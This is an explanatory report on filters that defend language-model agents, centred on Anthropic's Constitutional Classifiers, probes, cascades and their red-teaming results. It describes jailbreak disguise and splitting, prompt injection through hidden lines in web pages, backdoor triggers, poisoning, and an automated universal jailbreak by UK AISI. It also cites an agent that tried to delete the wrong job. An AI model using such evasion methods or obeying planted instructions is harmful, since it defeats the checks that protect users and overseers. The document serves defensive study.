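# Filtering as a defence for language-model agents against jailbreaks, backdoors, data poisoning, denial of service and hallucination

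## What a filter does and where it sits in an agent

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a passage, one fragment at a time. On its own, it answers a question and stops. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading material, calling tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and acting on the results until it has finished a task. A filter is any rule, program or model that inspects data and passes, removes, blocks or reroutes it. Filters can check an agent's inputs and outputs, the data passed between its steps, or the data used to train the model. The terms "guardrail", "shield" and "safety classifier" mostly mean the same thing.

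Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but one reason to add a filter is that refusal training holds up poorly inside agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in which harmful requests succeeded 12% of the time when it was a chatbot and 74% of the time when it had a browser. A filter is a separate piece of software, so it need not fail when the model does. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a filter for agents' commands, argues that an outside check requires no retraining and can catch mistakes that the trained model still makes. However, Shahriar and colleagues warn that a filter from the same family of models as the agent may have the same weaknesses.

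### One task, from training data to final answer

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for twelve people within the company's travel policy. Shahriar and colleagues describe an agent's loop in eight stages, and this task passes through all of them. The agent parses the request (perception), fetches the travel policy from the company's files (retrieval), works out what the policy allows (reasoning) and breaks the job into steps (planning). It then picks a tool, such as a hotel search (action selection), runs it (execution), reads the results (observation) and checks its own work (reflection). It may repeat the steps from action selection to observation dozens of times before it books anything.

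The earliest place for a filter is in the training data, where developers can remove harmful documents before the model learns from them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, judge on early evidence that this works better against complex abilities, such as helping to build weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. The datasets are also so large that developers can't easily be sure they have removed all the harmful material.

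The request comes next, and an input filter can read it before the agent does. The main advantage, according to *NeuroFilter* (2026), a design for protecting private data, is that the filter can stop an attack before the agent uses any computation on a reply. In the Lisbon task, the filter would find nothing because the manager is honest.

Strangers wrote the hotel pages, but their text enters the same stream as the manager's instructions. A page could contain a hidden line telling the agent to send the guest list somewhere else. If the agent follows such an instruction, planted in material it was only supposed to read, that is prompt injection. So an input filter can also sit between each tool and the agent, checking either what a page contains or only where it comes from. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives lists of approved web addresses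 as an example of checking origin. This kind of check matters for agents because they decide what to fetch as they go.

An output filter can examine the proposed action before the booking goes through, but it has to judge what the action would do, and filters designed for conversation are not good at that. *AgentTrust* gives the example of Llama Guard, a family of content classifiers from Meta, whose verdict on a command that wipes a disk depends on the surrounding words rather than on the command being irreversible. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that output filters lower the risk of an agent running malicious code directly, but can miss harm in the meaning of syntactically valid code.

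Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an action filter for the company's programming agent. The filter receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The engineers withhold the agent's commentary because a persuasive justification there could sway the filter's decision. The filter is meant to catch actions like one in the company's log, where a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

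The agent's answer to the manager comes last. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a framework for agents in commercial use, checks answers against one written list of what replies should look like and another of what they must not contain, including confidential information and claims to abilities the agent does not have.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that filtering inputs and outputs covers a model that reads one text and writes another, but not an agent. A document that an agent reads today can corrupt its long-term memory and steer an unrelated session weeks later. Several permitted actions can also add up to a harm that none of them causes alone. Chu presents a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. The theorem concerns Chu's own seven-layer model, so how well it applies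 to a real system depends on how cleanly the system's parts separate. It still seems right as a warning against relying on one filter in one place.

### Five threats and the traces they leave

A filter can act only on what it can see. The five threats differ a great deal in how much they show.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Jailbreaks can be detected in text, as an odd request or a harmful answer. In *SoK*, a review of 272 studies of prompt security, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe ways attackers make the request harder to detect, such as disguising its wording or splitting it into parts that look innocent. The answer is harder to disguise because it has to be useful to the attacker. This is a reason to use an exchange classifier, a filter that judges the output together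 with the input that led to it.

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data that a model trains on or retrieves from. The trace it leaves is the planted documents, which can be a very small part of the data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 documents in the training data made a model misbehave on particular prompts. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack on agents' stored knowledge that succeeded 62.6% of the time with fewer than one in a thousand entries poisoned.

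Poisoning is one way to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Until then, the model's text doesn't reveal the backdoor, and the trigger itself may look ordinary. In one attack that Shahriar and colleagues report, the trigger is a programmer's coding style. In another, the backdoor makes the agent call untrusted services but leaves its final answers correct, so a filter that checks only those answers would miss it. The backdoor may still leave a trace in the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

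Denial of service makes a system unusable or ruinously expensive, by exhausting its resources or by making it refuse legitimate work. Exhaustion shows up in the number of tool calls, the running time and the number of tokens (the fragments of text by which providers usually bill), though each message may look normal. Kim and colleagues mention costly calls to outside services, endless loops and excessive use of memory. One automated search in Shahriar and colleagues' survey found 36 previously unknown weaknesses of this sort in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. If the attacker instead gets the filter to block legitimate requests, the visible sign is a rise in blocked requests.

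A hallucination is a confident statement by a model that is false or unsupported, and it can occur without an attacker. He, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent*, class it as a technical fault, separate from deliberate attacks. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Large Model Based Agents*, stress that such output is plausible, which makes it hard to filter. If the agent tells the manager that the hotel allows free cancellation, a filter can check the claim only by comparing it with the hotel's terms or another source. Attackers can also exploit hallucinations. Kim and colleagues describe attackers registering malicious software packages under names that models tend to invent, so that an agent trying to install an imaginary package receives a malicious one.

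### Scores, thresholds and what follows a flag

Most filters give each item *x* a score *s(x)*, which is higher for more suspicious items, and flag the item if *s(x)* ≥ *t*, where *t* is a threshold that the operator chooses. A harmless item that the filter flags is a false positive, and a harmful item that it fails to flag is a false negative. Lowering *t* makes the filter flag more harmful items, but also more harmless ones. If the scores of harmful and harmless items overlap, no choice of *t* eliminates both kinds of error.

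*MAS-Guard* (2026), which tests filters for groups of agents, ran one published detector with a threshold of 0.9, so that only the most suspicious items counted as attacks. It also let an item pass if the detector crashed. Blocking every item that the detector cannot process would be more cautious, but it would also give attackers an easy way to halt the agent.

An operator can also set two score thresholds. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter that rejects high-scoring prompts and passes middling ones to the model, but then checks the model's answer. In one configuration, the filter blocked 517 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 181 unsafe prompts from XSTest before the model saw them. It also blocked 24 of XSTest's safe prompts, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous. The model refused only three more of these, so most of the needless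 refusals came from the filter. The automatic refusal detector, which relied on keywords, also mistook a good answer about pineapples joining political parties for a refusal.

Filters differ in where the score comes from. The simplest use written rules, such as a pattern that matches a forbidden command or a list of permitted addresses, and give a score of yes or no. Kim and colleagues find that such rules are strict and inflexible and take a lot of human effort. Other filters use statistical tests, which measure a property of a text without regard to its meaning. A common measure is perplexity, which is how improbable a string of words is according to a language model. Some machine-made attacks look like gibberish and have high perplexity, but fluent ones do not, and several attacks in Shahriar and colleagues' survey pass the test.

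A trained classifier learns its scores from labelled examples, as Llama Guard does. A language-model judge is a more general model that reads an instruction saying what to look for and gives a verdict, sometimes after reasoning. *Persona Guardrail* compares four designs: looking up similar text in a store of examples, a judge, a mixture of the two, and a specially trained classifier. It chooses the judge for its balance of speed, ease of deployment and ability to cope with different agents. *guardscope* (2026) describes a hybrid called GuardAgent, which turns a written safety request into program code that checks each of an agent's actions. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of its text. It can add very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use it.

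Operators often save money by chaining two filters into a cascade, in which a cheap filter checks everything and passes only what looks suspicious to a more expensive one. In Claude Code's action filter, for example, a fast yes-or-no check errs towards blocking, and slower reasoning then reviews whatever it flags. A cascade still involves a trade-off between the two kinds of error. By Anthropic's figures, the review cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous ones missed from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real cases.

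The operator has to decide what happens when a filter flags something. Blocking is the bluntest response. The filter can instead remove the suspicious part and pass the rest. A fallback sends the request to a less capable model, so the user still gets some answer. Escalation hands the decision to a person. Logging only records the event for later investigation.

Claude Code combines several of these. It passes suspicious web pages to the agent with a warning attached, and when it blocks an action, it tells the agent why so that the agent can look for a safer way. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and asks the user. Asking the user every time would be a weak safeguard, because Anthropic found that people approve 93% of the permission requests they see.

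### What small error rates do

Because harmful use is rare, even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it flags an exchange. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95 of those. The table compares two false-positive rates (the share of harmless exchanges that the filter blocks).

| | At 0.05% | At 0.38% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful exchanges blocked | 95 | 95 |
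| Harmful exchanges let through | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | about 500 | about 3,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | about 2% |

The filter finds harm equally well in both columns, but a reviewer would read about six flagged exchanges for each real case at the lower rate and about 41 at the higher. At the lower rate, 16% of flags are correct, which would be far too few to justify closing accounts but reasonable for sending an exchange to a second, slower filter.

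Filtering is harder in agents because one task gives the filter many chances to be wrong. If a filter checks each of *n* steps, blocks a harmless step with probability *q*, and makes its errors independently, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a task of 200 steps, that chance is about 10% if *q* is 0.05%, and about 55% if *q* is 0.4%, a rate that would pass unnoticed in a chatbot.

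This is less of a problem in practice. Errors are probably not independent, because a filter that wrongly flags one command in a project will tend to flag similar ones, so false positives are concentrated in fewer tasks. An interruption also need not end the task. If a false positive leads to a single retry, as it usually does in Claude Code, then 200 checks at a 0.4% false-positive rate mean 0.8 retries per task on average, which is only a nuisance. Claude Code also exempts file reads and edits inside the user's project from the check, so many steps carry no risk of a false positive.

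Repetition also helps attackers. If a filter stops 95% of attempts, each independently of the others, at least one of ten attempts gets through about 40% of the time. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries succeed at prompt injection against major models about half the time. If those tries were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim, therefore means little without the number of tries allowed.

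### What filters cost and how common they are

A filter requires domain knowledge, rules and real-time computing. Someone has to know which chemical questions are dangerous, or which medical claims are false, before rules or training examples can reflect this. Someone also has to decide what to block, and Kim and colleagues attribute false positives less to weak detection than to unclear boundaries between what is secure and what is not. Claude Code's action filter comes with more than twenty block rules, and customers can add their own. Running a filter also delays the user. In Shahriar and colleagues' survey, one light filter takes about 0.06 milliseconds, GuardAgent takes 6.3 seconds and 6,116 tokens per task, and some other defences take longer still. The workloads differ, so these figures cannot be used to rank the systems. Output filters generally take more time and computing than input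 filters, because they have to wait for the model's output and then process more text.

Filters are among the defences researchers propose most often for agents. Of the 92 papers in Shahriar and colleagues' survey that propose or evaluate a defence, 49 (53.3%) use a second model to watch inputs and proposed actions, 29 (31.5%) clean or filter inputs, and only six (6.5%) clean datasets. These categories overlap, and the counts don't measure how well the defences work. The main defence acts before the model computes anything in 72 of the papers, and afterwards in the other 20.

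Research on defences covers these threats unevenly. Among the 81 defence papers that Shahriar and colleagues could assign to a main attack, 30 deal with injection, 15 with poisoning and data extraction, and nine with jailbreaks. Denial of service and hallucination have no separate category. Kim and colleagues, who cover 60 defence methods, list hallucination among the risks that output filters address. For attacks that drain resources, they list system-wide monitoring, human approval and access control, but neither input nor output filters. Chu classifies attacks by the layer they hit and how long they take to unfold, and finds no published defence for seven of the 28 combinations, although three of those seven contain documented attacks.

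There is even less evidence on cost. Only 18 of the 92 defence papers in Shahriar and colleagues' survey measure security, delay, usefulness and cost together, and 36 discuss cost without giving figures.

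## Constitutional Classifiers: a filter against jailbreaks

Anthropic has built two generations of a filter called Constitutional Classifiers for its Claude models. The first dates from January 2025 and the second, which needs far less computing power, from January 2026. Both check conversations with Claude and stop those that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence on them is unusually full, because attackers have spent thousands of hours trying to break them and Anthropic has published how much computing power they use and how many refusals they cause.

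The filter's main target is the universal jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that an amateur weapon-maker would need detailed, correct answers at nearly every step of a long process, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. They illustrate this with a toy model of a project in which all fifty steps must succeed. With an unrestricted language model, the amateur gets each step right 95% of the time. With the filter in place, each question has a 60% chance of a full answer and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one, which works only half the time. The chance of success per step falls to 77% (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5), and the chance of completing all fifty steps falls from about 8% to about two in a million. The 60% figure favours the attacker, since it comes from the single best attacker in Anthropic's tests. However, the model also favours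 the filter, because a real amateur could notice a failed step and ask again.

### From written rules to a trained filter

Each filter starts from a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language for what to block and what to allow. In the chemical-weapons version, the rules on what to block cover obtaining, producing, formulating and delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's list of the most dangerous agents. They also cover ways to evade export controls. Using the treaty's list saves Anthropic much of the work of deciding which chemicals matter.

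The list of things to allow is much longer. It includes the chemistry of cooking, fireworks and batteries, school laboratory work, and making a sandwich. It also includes counterfeiting money and hacking into computers, which are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons, so this filter should leave them to other defences. Sharma and colleagues found that spelling out permitted topics was essential to limiting needless refusals.

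Language models then write the training examples. A version of Claude without refusal training produces requests covering every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. Software adds variants by translating the examples, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a separate automated process generates new attacks. Anthropic also adds ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors. If a new danger appears, the engineers can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain, without collecting data by hand. In the team's experience, however, adding poor-quality attack examples could make the classifier worse.

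The 2025 system has two classifiers trained on these examples. The input classifier reads the request before Claude answers. The output classifier reads only the answer, and after each token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Scoring every token lets users see the answer as Claude writes it, but some harmful text may appear before the filter stops the answer. Sharma and colleagues checked answers to 10,000 attacks and found that in 117 of them (1.17%), the text the user would have seen before the cut-off was already harmful.

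### What attackers found in 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype by red-teaming, which means inviting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. It chose 405 participants from 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 of the participants made a serious attempt. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and surveys that participants spent 4,720 hours trying to break the prototype (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

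A language model graded each answer against a checklist of key facts from an unrestricted model's answers. An answer passed if it earned at least half the points that an unrestricted model would earn. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. Nine passed on more than six, but none passed on more than five when answers had to be as detailed as an unrestricted model's. Under this stricter standard, the most successful participant passed on six questions with all their reports combined. Sharma and colleagues think many answers passed more by exploiting the grading than by beating the filter, because very long answers could collect points through length alone.

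One report did look like a universal jailbreak, but it was caused by a bug that released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues set it aside as a fault in the deployment. That is fair when judging the classifiers, but an attacker could still exploit such a bug.

The bigger problem with this result is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that refuses this much should stop many attacks, so the test mostly shows that a strong defence is possible if refusals don't matter.

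The improved version was more practical. The team fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they protected, and greatly expanded the list of harmless topics. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, of 10,000 machine-made jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the filter.

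Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each part contributes, using a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. These prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. The prototype's input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and the two classifiers together cut it to 0.5%. The starting rates in the two tests differ so much because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filter, so the answers scored poorly even without it. The machine-made set kept only prompts that worked on an unrestricted model.

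In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make the improved system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on it. For five days nobody got through all eight. Then four participants did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case, and the company paid the four $55,000 in total. The demonstration was easier to attack than a real system because participants could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas it could normally patch weaknesses as they appeared.

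### What the 2025 version cost

Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. The filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase was too small to be statistically significant in a sample of that size.

This figure applies only to the chemical-weapons constitution. When the team applied the same improved method to the broader constitution from the bounty programme, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, more than four times as high, so the choice of what to block greatly affected refusals. These rates are averages, and the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so a student of organic chemistry would be wrongly refused more often than someone asking about an unrelated subject.

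The team estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, based on Anthropic's list prices and a sample of 1,000 real exchanges. These exchanges averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. The two classifiers were the same size, and about 97% of the text they processed was input. Three alternatives that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge with written instructions cost more and stopped fewer jailbreaks.

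### Judging the answer together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the redesign. The earlier design judged inputs and outputs separately, so it could miss harm that is apparent only when a request and its answer are read together.

Hiding the harm in this way also makes the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scores 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but its score fell to 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. A model weakened this much gives much worse chemistry advice. But the gap between the two scores suggests that other attacks might weaken the model less, so it would be unwise to rely on this effect as a defence.

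The first change was to replace the pair with one exchange classifier. It scores the request alone, and then, as Claude writes, it scores each new batch of tokens in the context of everything before it. It reuses its earlier computations, so it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for each batch. The engineers gave it no special training. They found that an ordinary input classifier already worked well when they also showed it the answer.

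In new red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unrestricted model. Participants found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per query roughly halved. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours.

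The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because a Haiku-sized model now had to check the answers. In the rebuilt version of the old system, a smaller model did this. The increase is larger than expected from the 2025 token counts, in which output made up only 3% of the text. The earlier estimate was based on a classifier processing each answer in one go, which may explain some of the difference.

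*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open-weight classifier that also learns from a constitution but does not make this change. The classifier judges only the request, before the protected model responds, and labels it with the kind of risk involved. An operator can put it in front of any model or agent, but it can't catch harm that first appears in the answer, and it is meant as a first layer of defence.

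### A cheap first stage

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put the exchange classifier in a two-stage cascade. The first stage checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first-stage model was about a third of the size and price of the second.

If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

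and the first stage accounts for 0.33/0.43, or about 77%, of the total. Passing on fewer exchanges would therefore save little. Even if the first stage passed on nothing at all, the cost would fall only from 0.43 to 0.33.

Overall, the new system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier before it. The newer second-stage model and improvements to the surrounding software together account for a threefold reduction. This leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 (1/0.43) that the simple calculation gives.

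The two stages need different thresholds. When the first stage wrongly flags an exchange, it uses a little extra computing, but the user sees a refusal only if the second stage also flags it. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. The engineers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their own red-teaming data. They set the second so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

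Participants in the bounty programme found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. None of the five got the model to answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unrestricted model would. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result therefore doesn't show how well the cascade resists more capable attackers.

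### A probe on the model's own activations

Since the first stage took 77% of the cost, the next saving had to come from there. The engineers replaced the first-stage model with a probe, which reuses the activations that Claude computes anyway. At token *t*, the probe computes

*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ), where *z*ₜ = *W*ᵀ*ψ*ₜ + *b*

Here *ψ*ₜ is a long list of activations from all the model's layers, *W* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results, then adds *b* to get a raw score, *z*ₜ. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns this into a probability between 0 and 1, so a raw score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 3 becomes about 95%. Training finds values of *W* and *b* that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

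A probe needs very little computation by the standards of language models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, some 21,000 times as many.

A probe that acted on each token by itself would make too many mistakes, because a single odd activation could stop a harmless answer. The engineers therefore smooth the raw scores. During training, they replace each score with the average of the last *M*, and the best results came with *M* at about 16:

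*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens score −3 and one jumps to +10. On its own, the +10 would mean near-certain harm, but the average of all sixteen scores is about −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 10%. Harmful text should keep the score high for many tokens in a row, so averaging loses little, though too long a window made the probe worse. In live use, the probe keeps a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

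The other modification deals with a mismatch in the training data: each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges might have the same innocent opening, with only one later turning harmful. A standard loss (the measure of error that training reduces) counts every token equally. The shared opening is labelled "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other, so the loss pushes the probe's score for it towards 50%, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

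The engineers instead weight each token's error by how harmful the probe already takes the exchange to be at that point:

*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ · BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The sums start once there are *M* tokens to average. The constant τ controls how unequal the weights are. The team set it to 1, so a token with a score of +2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4.

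In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as its score rises when the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, the loss puts the most weight on the tokens that came closest to causing a false alarm. This suits a filter that checks text as the model writes it, because one wrong flag cuts off everything after it. The 2025 output classifier had the same mismatch, which its designers handled by gradually shifting the training towards the highest score so far. In the 2026 tests, the weighted loss with smoothing did better than this gradual shift.

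Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks by people whose work had not gone into the training data. With all the filters set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the classifier built on Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers or lacked the smoothing or the weighting did worse.

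There are two reasons for caution. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even when both flagged general conversation at the same rate. The team also cut the test conversations off at 20,000 tokens, roughly the average length of the exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled a year earlier. Agents can run for far longer, so the test gives little evidence of how the probe behaves deep into a long task.

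Averaging the probe's raw score with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the Haiku classifier's than a second text classifier's were, so the two could make up for some of each other's mistakes. The team chose the best mixture for each pair using the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but an even split did nearly as well. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. This is plausible, but the 7,000 attempts can't settle it, because they were a fixed set that nobody had adapted to the probe.

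In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to the Haiku classifier. The decision then rests on a mixture of the two:

*z*_final = 0.55 · *z*_probe + 0.45 · *z*_classifier

If the probe uses almost no compute, the system uses about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The earlier cascade used 43%, so the reduction is about eightfold, as the paper reports. According to Anthropic, the filter adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

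### Comparing the four systems

The table gives results from Cunningham and colleagues for all four systems. Computing cost is relative to a rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
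| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in computation is large and easy to believe. The security figures are much less certain because they rest on 13, two, five and one finds for the four systems. The last system had one find in 198,000 queries, which gives a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand. The top of that range is higher than the measured rate for the oldest system. Together, the three newer designs had eight finds in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one. If all the designs were equally secure, a difference at least this large in favour of the new ones would arise by chance about 4% or 5% of the time. Judging the whole exchange therefore probably helps, but there are too few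 finds to rank the three newer systems.

The conditions also changed between the tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic gave participants sample questions with their grading checklists, raised the top reward to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight target questions. Most of these changes should have made attackers more effective, in which case the table understates the improvement. The protected models also differed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the oldest design to Sonnet 4.5 for the newest. Cunningham and colleagues think the difference in models matters little, because in the earlier work the strength of the whole system depended mostly on the classifier. They also report that, as in 2025, bugs in the surrounding software allowed working jailbreaks during development.

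The refusal figure for the separate classifiers is 0.38% in the 2025 paper and 0.073% in the 2026 paper. The 2025 figure is the increase in refused conversations in a sample of 5,000, for a filter whose thresholds allowed up to 0.5% extra false positives on longer WildChat conversations. The 2026 figure is the share of queries refused in the first week of live use, for a rebuilt filter with different models, a broader constitution and thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The thresholds and the results both differ by a factor of about five, so the thresholds probably explain most of the difference in results.

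Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals compares the old 0.38% with the new 0.05%. Against the rebuilt version, the drop is from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it, perhaps because of the probe's weakness on harmless science. Its 0.05% comes from running the filter in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This figure counts every flagged query, including any that were flagged correctly, so the true false-positive rate may be lower.

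### Later tests

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested several versions of these filters before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* presents the most damaging public result, an automated attack that produced a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded under such conditions, and that the result would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. On biological questions not used to develop the attack, the average score for harmful detail rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic improvements to the prompts. The attack took about 660,000 queries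 and cost about $330. It also beat OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, for about $210.

That is more than three times as many queries as all the participants sent to Anthropic's final system. The number of jailbreaks people found per thousand queries is a poor guide to what an attacker could find by sending that many automatically.

However, the attack took UK AISI months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The testers also used accounts that were exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably have lost access after so many flags. UK AISI concludes that better classifiers alone may not be enough and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions. The low refusal rate of 0.05% makes this easier, because an honest user would trigger the filter about once in 2,000 queries,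 so an account with hundreds of flags stands out. Both companies have since developed countermeasures to this particular attack.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system, which the company compared with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, the system beat the human results in all but one of the tests within 48 hours. This should help find weaknesses early, but it also suggests that the bounties missed a fair number of them.

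UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but they have become harder to find. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, describes the time rising from ten minutes to seven hours for some models. Davies attributes such gains to engineering effort, because more capable models were generally hardly more resistant.

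Constitutional Classifiers are one layer of defence among several. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that the live filter missed. It also exempts some users from the live filter's restrictions, so someone has to decide who qualifies.

In a newer layer, Claude assesses each conversation right after it has answered. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that this method, tested on the 2026 model Claude Fable 5, caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs only a short instruction and a few tokens for the verdict. The false-positive rate was 1%, twenty times the share of traffic that the live filter refuses. That rate is tolerable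 for choosing which conversations to review but would be far too high for blocking them.

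## Claude Fable 5: a strict filter in public use

Constitutional Classifiers flagged only about 0.05% of traffic in Anthropic's tests, but they covered a narrow group of weapons. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that covered most of biology and much of cybersecurity, and these affected many more people.

The filters were strict mainly because the model was skilled at hacking. In April, Anthropic had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that protect important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it released the successor to the Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. The same underlying model went to everyone as Fable 5, with strict filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month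 before launch by moving staff from other teams.

Anthropic describes the filters as an extension of its earlier classifiers. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model). On earlier Claude models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the biology filter partly because the new models could do real scientific work. Without special training, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

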